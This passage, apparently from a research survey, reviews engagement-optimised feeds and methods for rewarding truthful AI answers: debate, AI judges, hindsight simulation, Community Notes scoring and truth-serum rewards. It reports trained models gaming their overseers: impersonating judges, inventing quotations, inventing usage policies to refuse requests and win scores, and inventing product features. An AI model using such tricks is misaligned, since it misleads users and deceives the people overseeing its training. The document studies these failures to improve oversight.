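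In their model, each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self. The reflective self gets an average value $v$ from each item it wants, and gives up $W$, the value of doing something else. After each item, it wants to continue with probability $q$. But with probability $p$ an item hooks the impulsive self, which moves on to the next one without asking. The reflective self therefore enjoys $1/(1-q)$ items on average, and the impulsive self then adds another $p/(1-p)$ that bring no value and still cost $W$ each:

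$$\text{items} = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad \text{welfare} = \frac{v-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

Welfare here means the reflective self's net gain from a visit. Let $v$ be 2 and $W$ be 1.

| Content | $p$ | $q$ | Items per visit | Welfare per visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0.80 | 5 | 5 |
| More compulsive | 0.50 | 0.80 | 6 | 4 |
| Much more compulsive | 0.80 | 0.80 | 9 | 1 |
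| More interesting | 0 | 0.89 | 9 | 9 |

A platform that measures only the length of visits can't distinguish the last two rows, although one user gains nine times as much as the other. If $p$ rises above five sixths, a visit becomes a net loss for the reflective self and the user stops coming. Engagement climbs to ten items and then drops to zero, like that of a heavy user who suddenly deletes their account.

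Making content more compulsive can raise users' welfare for a while before lowering it, if the same change also makes each item more valuable. Kleinberg and colleagues conclude that a platform needs evidence besides users' behaviour, such as surveys, to know whether a change has made content more valuable or only more compulsive.

### Do feeds change minds?

If ranking for engagement makes people angrier, removing it ought to help. During the 2020 US election, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) tested this on Facebook and Instagram in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*. They moved consenting users from the usual feed to one that showed the newest posts first. These people spent much less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes and their hostility to the other party didn't detectably change. Related experiments that cut reshared posts, or posts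 from like-minded sources, didn't change attitudes either, according to the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*

This is strong evidence against the idea that an algorithm keeps people polarised from week to week. It is weaker evidence about ranking for quality, because sorting posts by date doesn't select the best ones. The chronological feeds contained more political content and more from untrustworthy sources, though Facebook users saw less incivility. Everyone else was also still writing posts for the old algorithm.

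Turning an algorithm off may also not undo its earlier effects. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to its algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm moved views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Switching the other way had no comparable effect. The algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following those accounts after switching to the chronological feed. Neither switch changed hostility between parties.

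That finding makes the 2020 results less reassuring, but it comes from the 24% of users who had chosen the chronological feed, and they may differ from other users. The experiment also tested X's algorithm as a whole, so it can't show how much of the shift came from rewarding engagement.

Other researchers have left the algorithm running and used a browser extension to reorder its output. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025), 1,256 users of X took part for ten days during the 2024 campaign. Moving hostile and antidemocratic posts down the feed made people about two degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree scale, and showing more of them made people about two and a half degrees colder. Visits, time spent and sharing did not measurably change.

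*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) was a larger and longer study, which tested five alternative rankings on 9,386 desktop users of Facebook, Reddit and X over six months. Some raised posts that showed compassion or reasoning, and one added reliable news. Together they narrowed the gap between people's feelings about the two parties by about 1.5 degrees. Daily use fell by 22 seconds on Facebook and 12 on Reddit but rose by 19 on X, so not all of the existing rankings were maximising engagement.

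Participants also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, mainly in the groups that saw more news or more posts that defied political stereotypes. A company that judged the rankings by user approval might therefore have rejected those two, including one of the two that most reduced hostility. People's knowledge of the news did not measurably improve, even when the extension added news to their feeds.

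### A button for trust

Reordering a feed doesn't change its users' own incentive to post things that get likes. In *Changing the incentive structure of social media platforms*, Globig, Holtz and colleagues (2023) changed that incentive by adding "trust" and "distrust" buttons to a simulated platform. Their six experiments had 951 participants.

In the first, people reacted to 100 posts from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, half of them false. They distinguished true posts from false ones better with the new buttons than with "like" and "dislike". A second group then chose which of the same posts to share, and saw how many reactions of one kind each shared post received. The researchers subtracted the proportion of false posts that people shared from the proportion of true posts that they shared.

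| Feedback on shared posts | True minus false |
|---|---|
| None | 8.4 points |
| Likes or dislikes | 8.5 points |
| Trusts or distrusts | 18.0 points |

Likes did no better than no feedback at getting people to share true posts rather than false ones. With the new trust buttons, people shared roughly 40% of the true posts and 22% of the false ones. The buttons didn't reduce activity either. In a later experiment, people shared 36% of posts when they saw both kinds of trust reaction, compared with 30% when they saw likes and dislikes.

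These participants had no followers to please, and no political party was urging supporters to press "trust" on its own claims. The feedback also worked only because participants could tell true from false better than chance. A chatbot company could easily copy the idea by asking "Do you trust this answer?" in place of a thumbs-up, but the parent who thinks that summer comes from being closer to the Sun would still press yes on an answer that said so.

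### A feed selects, a chatbot writes

The parallel is best supported where people's behaviour differs from their considered judgment. Twitter's users spent more time with an algorithm whose selection of political tweets they liked less. Similarly, OpenAI's testers returned more often to a version of GPT-4o that the company soon withdrew. In both cases, an easily measured number rose while something the company cared about got worse.

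Asking people what they value closes only part of that gap. The two-selves model assumes that the reflective self is always right about its own interests, so it explains regret better than sycophancy. Someone who thinks over a flattering reply and is still glad of it has no conflict between selves, though the reply may be false. YouTube had this problem with viewers who were satisfied with flat-earth videos, and had to bring in outside judges. The readers in Milli's study still favoured their own side when asked to reflect. Better surveys could help train a chatbot to stop padding its replies or asking questions just to keep people talking, but they are less likely to help train it to tell users they are wrong.

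The findings about outrage apply less well to chatbots. On a feed, one person's angry comment helps spread a post to other people, and authors who notice this write angrier posts. A private conversation has no such audience and no rival authors, so training a chatbot for approval should favour soothing its user over enraging them. The incentive to provoke anger can return when chatbots are used to write public posts, as they were in the simulated contests in *Moloch's Bargain*.

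A ranking algorithm can only choose among existing posts, hardly any of which concern one reader's quarrel with her sister, whereas a chatbot can write the exact reassurance she wants. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) reports a controlled experiment in which personalised rankings that rewarded engagement increased polarisation, and a chatbot's reply can be far more personal than a ranking. The small effects of changing feeds therefore don't show that a chatbot's influence will be small. In Cheng's live chats, a single supportive or blaming conversation affected how far people thought they were in the right, though a view of one quarrel is probably easier to shift than feelings about a political party.

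The same ability could make a chatbot better than any feed. A chatbot can find and explain the mistake in the parent's own sentence about the seasons, which even a good YouTube video can't do.

A chatbot's errors are harder for others to catch because its replies are private. Strangers can argue with a false social media post, and on X they can attach a correction through Community Notes. Researchers also lack a useful comparison for chatbots. Milli's and Gauthier's teams could audit X without the company's help because it offered a chronological feed to compare with the algorithmic one. The nearest equivalent for a chatbot is the same model before preference training, which outsiders can obtain only for open models.

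Subscriptions may give chatbot companies better incentives than advertising gives social media companies. Most social media companies sell advertising, so in the two-selves model their income depends on the number of items a user consumes. Subscription income depends more on the user's welfare, because the reflective self decides whether to keep paying. Suppose a subscription costs the user the equivalent of 2 units per visit in the example above. The user would pay for the content with $p$ at 0.5, which gives a welfare of 4 before the fee, but would cancel at 0.8, where welfare before the fee is only 1. A free service could keep showing the more compulsive content and earn advertising income from nine items. Long conversations also raise a chatbot company's computing costs, while its income from a flat fee stays the same.

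This protection has limits. People forget to cancel, most of ChatGPT's users pay nothing, and Meta built its AI characters for engagement from the start. Subscribers may also be happy to pay for flattery. OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update reached users more than nine months before ChatGPT carried any advertising.

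## Can human and AI judges be made to reward truth instead of persuasion?

Subscribers who happily pay for flattery usually can't tell that it is false. Paid raters and AI judges are similarly limited because they can only reward what they believe, so a model can score well by predicting their verdict instead of reporting the facts. Researchers have tried having a second model criticise each answer, giving the judge written rules, simulating the consequences of advice before anyone rates it, and counting approval only when it comes from people who usually disagree with each other. Some of these methods have worked well in experiments, but models still learn to exploit an improved judge's remaining mistakes.

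### The diamond and the camera

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine an AI that runs the machinery protecting a diamond in a vault. Its plans are too complicated for people to follow, so it predicts what a camera in the vault will show after each plan, and people approve the plans whose predicted footage looks good. Footage of the diamond on its pedestal looks good even if a thief has taken the diamond and tampered with the camera.

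To predict that footage, the AI has to take the tampering into account, so the information people need should be somewhere in its calculations. The obvious way to extract it is to train a "reporter", an extra part of the model that answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People can supply the right answers for simple cases they fully understand. But two different kinds of reporter would pass this training. A *direct translator* puts what the AI has worked out into human terms, while a *human simulator* works out what a person watching the footage would conclude. The two agree on every simple case but disagree when the footage is misleading.

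Mistakes in the training labels favour the human simulator. Suppose people label 1,000 cases and tampering fools them in 20. The direct translator's answers match 980 of the labels and the human simulator's match all 1,000, so the human simulator scores higher. One proposal in the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* uses pairs of imagined worlds with identical footage, one where the diamond is safe and one where it is gone. A human simulator has to give the same answer in both, so training could reward reporters whose answers differ.

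This is a thought experiment, and Christiano, Cotra and Xu say it isn't obvious which reporter training would produce. But ordinary raters are often in the same position as someone watching the camera. In the study by Wen and colleagues, reviewers approved code after seeing it pass a few simple tests, though it failed many others.

### A game in which lying should lose

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed giving the judge help from a second model. Two debaters each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A person picks the winner, and training rewards one debater exactly as much as it penalises the other. In the paper's example, Alice recommends a holiday in Alaska and Bob recommends Bali. The judge prefers Bali until Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two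 weeks. Because a debater gains by mentioning any fact that hurts the other side, the judge didn't need to think of passports.

The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Counting prime numbers shows how this could work even when the judge couldn't answer the question alone. Suppose Alice claims there are 78,500 primes below a million, when there are 78,498. Alice must say how many are in each half of the range. At least one of those counts is wrong, since two correct counts would add up to the correct total. Bob, the other debater, points to a wrong count, and Alice must split that half in the same way. After about 20 rounds, the debaters disagree about a single number. The judge only has to do some addition and check whether that number is prime.

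Irving and colleagues express the general case as a formula:

$$\exists x_0\, \forall x_1\, \exists x_2 \cdots\; H(q, x_0, x_1, x_2, \ldots) = 1$$

Here $q$ is the question, the $x$'s are the debaters' statements in turn, and $H$ is 1 if the judge sides with Alice. Alice can win if she has an opening statement that leaves her a good response to whatever Bob says, and so on to the end. With perfect debaters, a judge limited to quick calculations could settle any problem in the class PSPACE, which includes finding the best move in a game of Go with a limited number of turns. Irving and colleagues call this an analogy, since real models don't debate perfectly and human judges make mistakes.

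### How much debate helps a judge

In the best-known test, judges answered questions about science-fiction stories that the debaters could read but the judges couldn't. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) compared debate with two alternatives, giving the judge no help and "consultancy", in which a single model argues for one answer, right or wrong, while the judge asks questions.

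| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Person | 60% | 78% | 88% |

The researchers then made the models more persuasive by generating several arguments and choosing the one most likely to win. This made judges more accurate in debates, where an opponent argued back, and less accurate in consultancies, where no one did. However, a tool in this experiment marked quotations that really came from the story, so the debaters could offer evidence the judge had reason to trust.

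Debate helps less when the judge can already see all the evidence. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, added tasks in mathematics, coding and logic. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the consultant defended a randomly chosen answer. But Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) report in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* that without hidden information, debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

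Carro and colleagues ran experiments with 507 people on little-known scientific and technological developments. About half of the judges began with a false belief about the topic. Each chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate, but was about 50% after consultancy. The gain from debate is a real improvement, but guessing would score 50%, and people still picked the false statement in more than four cases out of ten. Debate had mixed effects on AI judges. GPT-5.2 improved from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, although that drop could be due to chance.

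Whether debate helps may depend partly on how good the critic is. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found that, on code and logic problems, debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Most of the gain came from the critic's opening position, and later rebuttals made no difference.

Irving's central claim also looks doubtful for the people who most need help. In one-to-one conversations with language models, people who were unsure of an answer were about as easy to persuade of a falsehood as of the truth, according to *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026). Falsehoods were less persuasive only to people who were already confident of the truth. Unlike judges in a debate, these participants heard no opposing argument, but the result suggests that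 truth has little persuasive advantage of its own.

### Burying the flaw

A dishonest debater can also divide an easy question into claims so difficult that the opponent can't find the false one, even if both debaters know that it exists. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, call this the obfuscated arguments problem and note that it arose naturally in earlier experiments. Their solution changes what the opponent has to do:

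1. A "prover" answers the question and breaks the argument into smaller claims.
2. An "estimator" gives each claim a probability of being true.
3. The prover picks one claim and says whether its probability is too high or too low.
4. They debate that claim in the same way, until they reach one that a person can check.

The estimator no longer has to find the flaw. If the prover can't tell which claim is false either, it can't reliably pick out a wrong probability. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover while using a similar amount of computing.

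However, the method also rejects some correct arguments. Suppose an argument has 100 independent steps and fails if any one of them is false. If each step is 99.9% likely to be true, the whole argument has about a 90% chance of holding. If each is 99% likely, the chance is only about 37%. Hardly anyone can tell 99% from 99.9% when judging a step, so the method rejects such arguments, and the guarantee for honest provers covers only conclusions that still hold when the probabilities change slightly. An earlier version of the main theorem defined this condition incorrectly, and the July 2026 version corrects the error.

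Training may not find the best strategy even when a theorem correctly identifies it. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained two copies of a Llama model to play the game on reading questions, and neither truthful nor robust reasoning emerged. They blame a mismatch between the game's incentives and what models can learn from this kind of training. But their models had only about a billion parameters and sometimes failed to produce a valid probability, so the experiment is weak evidence about larger ones.

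### Training against a critic

The best evidence that debate can improve training comes from Google DeepMind. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model on competition-style mathematics, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model supplies the reward.) They used an answer key only to measure accuracy.

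In the ordinary version, the model wrote a solution and the judge decided whether it was right. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, which argued against the solution before the judge decided. The judge voted eight times. If six votes accepted the solution, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

Without the critic, accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell, even as the reward kept climbing. The solver learned to add comments that impersonated the judge or the critic, and by 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained them. With the critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training on the answer key reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between training without the critic and training on the answer key. The stability matters more than the two extra points, because a developer without an answer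 key wouldn't know when to stop training.

But the critic learned to manipulate the judge. It used bold type and capital letters and called minor ambiguities fatal errors, and when the judge was weakened, it invented quotations. In early runs without a length limit, the critic won nearly every debate and accuracy collapsed. The researchers therefore limited its replies to 150 words or fewer, which left little room to explain a subtle mistake. Letting the solver rebut the critic largely made up for the weakened judge.

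Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a blog post with the same title, compare the critic to a defence lawyer who argues as hard as possible regardless of the truth. They say it is acceptable for the critic to lie because the finished product uses only the solver's first answer. That is reasonable if the lying stays in the critic's role, but both roles used the same parameters, so training that teaches the model to solve problems also teaches it to bluff. Kenton and colleagues leave to future work the question of how this training affects deception in other settings. They also warn that persuasive or sycophantic arguments may be harder to detect on subjects with no objective answer. Training experiments have not yet shown that debate can prevent sycophantic advice, such as telling someone that they needn't apologise.

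### Written rules for an AI judge

Developers often have no practical alternative to an AI judge, because the record of an AI agent's work can run to millions of words, too many for people to read every time they need a score for training. An AI judge also avoids some of the problems of human approval, since it doesn't get tired and has no stake in the user's disputes. Developers can tell it to put accuracy above tone in every answer, and have it rescore the same answers if they change the rule. But a judge told to reward accuracy will still reward wrong answers that it mistakes for accurate ones.

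AI judges have biases too. The judges Khan and colleagues used were swayed by the order and length of the arguments, so the researchers ran each debate twice with the order reversed and imposed strict word limits. Kenton and colleagues showed their judge two solutions side by side, a common way to get fairer comparisons, but the solver learned to exploit the judge even faster.

Asking the judge to reason before giving a score helps somewhat. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) had a large open model score answers from 0 to 9 according to written rules on accuracy, helpfulness, harmlessness and following instructions. They trained smaller judges to imitate its scores, then trained chatbots against those judges. When the small judges gave scores without reasoning, the chatbots' rewards rose while their scores from the large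 model fell. Giving these judges detailed marking criteria didn't solve the problem.

Chatbots trained against reasoning judges earned high scores from the large model by refusing the request, inventing a usage policy that seemed to forbid it, and adding an assessment that praised the refusal. They did so even though the large model's instructions already included a rule against answers designed to game the score. The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, the judge for a public creative writing test, where a small Llama model beat the baseline, Gemini 2.0 Flash, about 90% of the time and ranked above several far more capable models. A developer who looked only at the scores would have thought the training was a great success.

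A panel of judges can correct one judge's mistakes, but it helps less when the judges make the same ones. If three judges are each wrong on 10% of answers, and their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong on only 2.8%. In practice, their mistakes overlap. *SLMJury* (2026) combined leading small models into panels of three, and the best panel was right 89.61% of the time, compared with 89.55% for the best single judge. Models trained on similar text presumably share many misconceptions, and adding more of these models to a panel won't remove them.

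### Rating advice after its consequences

A judge may do better knowing what an answer led to. Collecting ratings a month later would help only if the user had discovered any mistake in it by then. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, instead simulate the consequences straight away. The same group created the simulated shop described earlier, where the assistant learned to invent product features.

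In the new version, a simulated shopper talks to the assistant and decides whether to buy something. Another model then reveals the outcome, such as that the new television can't show 8K video. Only then does the shopper compare the service with an alternative and say which was better, and the assistant trains on those choices. The difference from ordinary ratings can be written as

$$V_{\text{now}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b_{\text{user}}}[U(s)], \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b_{\text{sim}}}[U(s)]$$

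where $s$ is the state of the world, $U$ is how good the user's decision turns out to be, and $b_{\text{user}}$ and $b_{\text{sim}}$ are the beliefs of the user and the simulator. Let a suitable television be worth 1 and an unsuitable one −1. If a false claim raises the shopper's confidence that a television is suitable from 30% to 90%, $V_{\text{now}}$ rises from −0.4 to 0.8. The simulator ignores the sales talk and uses the product details, so $V_{\text{hindsight}}$ stays at −1.

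Liang and colleagues then tested the trained assistants on 200 people, who made pretend purchases.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the chat (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People liked the two assistants about equally until they learned what they had bought, so thumbs-up ratings given before then would hardly have distinguished the assistants. The benefit of hindsight training carried over unevenly to other subjects. On standard tests, it raised the starting model's average score for avoiding hallucination from 0.44 to 0.50, but lowered its sycophancy score only from 68.5% to 66.7%.

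The simulation may be wrong. Liang and colleagues argue that such errors give the assistant no incentive to deceive, because nothing it says changes the simulator's estimates. This is true, but the assistant can still steer the user towards decisions that the simulator overrates. Suppose one treatment works 40% of the time and another 55%, but the simulator estimates 70% for the first. Training will reward the assistant for recommending the worse treatment. In the shop example, the simulator could look up whether a television had 8K video, but for most advice there is no such list. If the simulator contained the myth about the seasons, it would predict that the parent's daughter would be praised for repeating it at school, and training would reward the assistant for teaching it.

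### Approval from both camps

Some rating errors come from political loyalty, and a company can reduce these by comparing people who usually disagree. Community Notes, the system that X uses to attach corrections to posts, works this way. Users write notes and rate one another's as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). The algorithm, which *Birdwatch* (2022) introduced under the system's original name, predicts the rating that user $u$ will give note $n$:

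$$\hat r_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

Here $\mu$ is a baseline for all ratings, $i_u$ is how generous the rater is, and $i_n$ is how helpful the note seems after accounting for the other terms. The viewpoint terms $f_u$ and $f_n$ have the same sign when the rater and note lean the same way, so their product raises the predicted rating. The algorithm infers these viewpoints from patterns in the ratings, without anyone labelling users as left or right. It shows a note only if $i_n$ is at least 0.40.

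In this invented case, 80 raters lean left ($f_u = -1$) and 20 lean right ($f_u = 1$). The baseline is 0.2, and all raters are equally generous ($i_u = 0$).

| | Left-leaning raters who say "helpful" | Right-leaning raters who say "helpful" | All raters | $f_n$ | $i_n$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 100% | 0% | 80% | −0.5 | 0.30 |
| Note B | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0 | 0.50 |

Note A would win a simple vote. But in the formula, its success with the left comes from shared politics, which raises the left's rating by 0.5 (0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5 = 1), while opposing politics lowers the right's by the same amount (0.2 + 0.3 − 0.5 = 0). Note A's own term of 0.30 is too low, so X would hide it and show Note B.

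The real algorithm also penalises large values, and it penalises $i_n$ five times as heavily as the viewpoint terms, according to *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026). It therefore attributes approval to politics where it can. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) calculates that the penalty has the same effect as adding about nine ratings that show no helpfulness to every note. Note B would need 36 ratings to reach 0.40. A third of the roughly 530,000 notes that had passed the algorithm's other main tests were hidden only because they needed more ratings of the same quality.

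*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposes using this score to train language models, a method it calls reinforcement learning from community feedback. A model would write notes, and its reward would be the predicted value of $i_n$, plus a bonus for novelty. Compared with training on ordinary approval, this should give the model much less reason to flatter one political side, since praise from that side alone would earn little reward.

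But both camps can agree on something false. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) describes $i_n$ as a measure of perceived helpfulness. If left and right both think that summer comes from being closer to the Sun, a note that repeats the myth can get a high score. A true statement that one side rejects will get a low score, so a model trained on these scores might learn to avoid divisive facts. The main Community Notes model also places everyone on a single scale of viewpoints, as *Two Fault Lines* (2026) explains, so it may miss disagreements that don't follow that divide. It wouldn't discourage a chatbot from siding with a user against the user's sister, because there is no reason to expect left and right to disagree about that.

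Raters also have an incentive to guess the consensus. According to *Auditing the Auditors* (2026), people who mark a note as helpful may receive negative feedback if the algorithm later classifies it as unhelpful. A rater who knows that an unpopular note is correct may do better by predicting how others will rate it, as the human simulator does.

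## Can truth be rewarded when nobody holds the answer key?

People who rate Community Notes may do better by guessing the consensus than by reporting what they know. In 2004 the economist Drazen Prelec proposed a payment scheme that reduces this incentive without anyone checking the answers. His Bayesian Truth Serum asks people for an answer and a prediction of how others will answer, and it pays more for answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted. Researchers have recently trained language models with rewards based on this scheme and related ones. Others wait for an event to settle the question, or test whether a model's stated beliefs are consistent with each other. Rewards computed from other answers can get a model to report what it believes, but they can't supply a fact that is missing from all the answers, whereas an event can.

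### Commoner than predicted

*Consensus is Not Verification* (Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) gives a worked example in which people are asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. In it, 80% wrongly say yes and expect 95% of people to agree. The other 20% know that the capital is Harrisburg, but they expect 80% of people to say yes, because Philadelphia is more famous. The average prediction for "no" is therefore 8%, while its actual share is 20%. A majority vote gets the question wrong, but a rule that picks the answer given more often than people predicted gets it right.

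Prelec's score turns this idea into a payment for each person. Someone who gives answer $k$ and predicts that a share $y_j$ of the group will give each answer $j$ earns

$$\underbrace{\log\frac{\bar x_k}{\bar y_k}}_{\text{information score}} + \underbrace{\sum_j \bar x_j \log\frac{y_j}{\bar x_j}}_{\text{prediction score}}$$

Here $\bar x_j$ is the share of the group that gave answer $j$, and $\bar y_k$ is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions for answer $k$. The prediction score is zero for a perfect prediction and negative otherwise.

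Suppose six people in a group of eight say "false", two say "true", and all eight predict an even split. Answering "false" earns $\log(0.75/0.5)$, about 0.41, and answering "true" earns $\log(0.25/0.5)$, about −0.69. Everyone also loses 0.13 for the poor prediction. Each of the six therefore gets a total of 0.27, and each of the two gets −0.82. The eight totals add up to zero, as they always do with this score.

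Honesty earns a higher expected score because people's own opinions are evidence about what others think. Suppose there are two equally likely kinds of question. On one kind, 80% of people believe "false", and on the other, 80% believe "true". Someone who believes "false" should conclude that the first kind is 80% likely and that about 68% of the group will say "false". Someone who believes "true" should expect only 32% to say it. When 80% do say "false", the average prediction is only about 58%, because those who believe "true" lower it, so "false" is more common than predicted. Over both kinds of question, a person who believes "false" can expect an information score of about 0.13 for saying so and −0.43 for saying "true". The prediction score averages about −0.13 either way, so the expected total is 0 for honesty and −0.56 for lying. This calculation assumes a large group in which everyone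 else is honest.

### Sixty-four answers to one question

Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, used this score to train SmolLM3-3B, a small open model. The model answered each question 64 times, giving a predicted percentage each time, and these answers served as the respondents. The true-or-false questions covered subjects such as science, health and common myths. Every training prompt included a user's opinion designed to sway the model.

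Before training, adding the user's opinion flipped 23% of the model's answers on 100 test questions. Afterwards it flipped 4%, and accuracy with the opinion present rose from 80% to 93%. The researchers also repeated the procedure with other rewards. The table shows changes in percentage points.

| Reward | Answers flipped by the user's opinion | Accuracy with the opinion present |
|---|---|---|
| Full Bayesian Truth Serum | −19.0 | +13 |
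| Information score only | +24.5 | −29 |
| Prediction score only | −13.6 | +11 |
| Correct answers (uses labels) | −18.0 | +17 |
| Peer Truth Serum | −15.0 | +14 |
| Robust Bayesian Truth Serum | +11.3 | −13 |

Training on the full score worked about as well as rewarding correct answers. Accuracy differed by four percentage points, and the researchers trained each version only once.

With the information score alone, nothing kept the predictions accurate, and the model drifted towards giving one answer to everything. When tested with the training prompt, this broken model even appeared less sycophantic, because it never changed its answer. Only its accuracy, which was about 50% during training, showed the problem.

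The third row is harder to explain, because training on the prediction score alone produced most of the improvement even though that score doesn't depend on which answer the model gives. Mytsyk and colleagues suggest that majority answers may tend to come with better predictions, so training on predictions indirectly favours those answers. The instructions also told the model that it would earn more for an answer that was more common than expected, which may have changed its behaviour regardless of the reward it actually received. Mytsyk and colleagues didn't test either explanation.

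The last two rows come from related reward schemes. Peer Truth Serum rewards an answer for matching another answer, and gives a larger reward if that answer has been rare. Robust Bayesian Truth Serum has a better theoretical guarantee, since it makes honesty the best strategy in groups as small as three, but it failed here. The researchers conjecture that the extra reward for rarer answers is what reduces sycophancy. They concede that Robust Bayesian Truth Serum may have been too noisy, because it scores each answer against two others instead of all 64.

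The theory assumes that each answer either reports the model's belief or, at a fixed rate, copies the user. In a large group, copied answers then earn less on average than honest ones. But a group in which every answer states the opposite of the model's belief would earn as much as an honest group. And if all 64 answers agree with the user and confidently predict that agreement, they all score zero and the model learns nothing. So the method works only if the model still gives its own view some of the time.

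The results on other models were weaker. Under an ordinary prompt, flips did not fall in small versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma, although Qwen had flipped only 10% of its answers to begin with. They fell by nine points in Phi-3, but the researchers had used correct answers to choose which saved copy of that model to test. In five-turn conversations where a user kept pushing back, all five models held their positions for longer, three of them significantly.

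Training on synthetic examples with correct answers, a method Wei, Huang and colleagues introduced in 2023, reduced flips to 1% with about an eightieth of the computing. True-or-false trivia is easy to label, so the truth serum would be worth the extra computing mainly on questions that nobody can label, and training with it hasn't been tested on those. The truth serum also needs short answers that a program can count, which rules out most advice.

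Even where it works, the score rewards the model's own belief. If a model has learned that the tilt of the Earth's axis causes the seasons but tends to agree with a parent who blames distance from the Sun, this training can make it correct the parent again. If most of the model's answers give distance as the cause, the training will reward the myth. Mytsyk and colleagues acknowledge that their reward would preserve such an error. Philadelphia's skeptics could win because they knew something the majority didn't, whereas 64 answers from one model all draw on the same knowledge.

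### Helping a weaker model guess

Comparing different models might bring in more knowledge. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, reward an answer for helping a third model predict what someone else will answer. Let $A_1$ and $A_2$ be two models' answers to the same question. A third model, which can be much weaker, estimates the probability of $A_2$ before and after reading $A_1$. The first model then earns

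$$\log P(A_2 \mid A_1) - \log P(A_2)$$

If reading $A_1$ raises the probability of $A_2$ from 20% to 40%, the reward is 0.69, and if it lowers the probability to 10%, the reward is −0.69. The idea is that an informative answer helps predict what others will say because it reveals something about the question. Somebody who has solved a tricky problem can often guess where other people will go wrong, but a wrong solution is little help in predicting the right one.

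Qiu and colleagues first trained Llama-3.1-8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then collected new answers to questions from 85 subjects from four copies of Llama, one of them instructed to deceive. These answers were scored without an answer key, and the damaged model was trained to prefer high-scoring answers over low-scoring ones. The training recovered most of the lost accuracy, even though the model whose predictions were used for scoring had only 135 million parameters. Having a judge with 7 billion parameters rate the answers instead worked less well.

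Separate tests measured how well scores distinguished honest answers from deceptive ones. AI judges did worse than guessing when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times their size, but peer prediction still worked when the size gap was more than a hundredfold. A judge has to decide whether a persuasive answer is right, while the predictor only has to estimate whether one answer makes another more likely.

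The training only recovered knowledge that Llama had before the researchers damaged it. Three of the four copies also answered honestly, so honest answers were in the majority. If most of the models shared a misconception, an answer repeating it could best predict what the others would say. The theory covers a single model that deceives while the rest are honest, but not models that collude. Evaluating a model this way takes roughly twice as much computation as using a judge.

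### When the majority is wrong

A simpler method rewards agreement itself. In test-time reinforcement learning, which Zuo and colleagues introduced in 2025, a model answers a question many times and the most common answer serves as the answer key. Researchers have used this method to improve reasoning, but Mytsyk and colleagues know of no attempt to use it to reduce sycophancy. The table compares this reward with the information score for the group of eight, under two predictions.

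| Average prediction for "false" | Information score: "false" (six answers) | Information score: "true" (two answers) | Majority reward: "false" | Majority reward: "true" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.41 | −0.69 | 1 | 0 |
| 90% | −0.18 | 0.92 | 1 | 0 |

The majority reward does not use the predictions, so it would always go to "Philadelphia". If most of a model's answers flatter the user, rewarding the majority answer also makes flattery more common.

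Voting also lowers accuracy when a model is usually wrong. If each of 25 independent answers has a 40% chance of being right, the majority is right only about 15% of the time, and training the model on the majority answer would make right answers even rarer.

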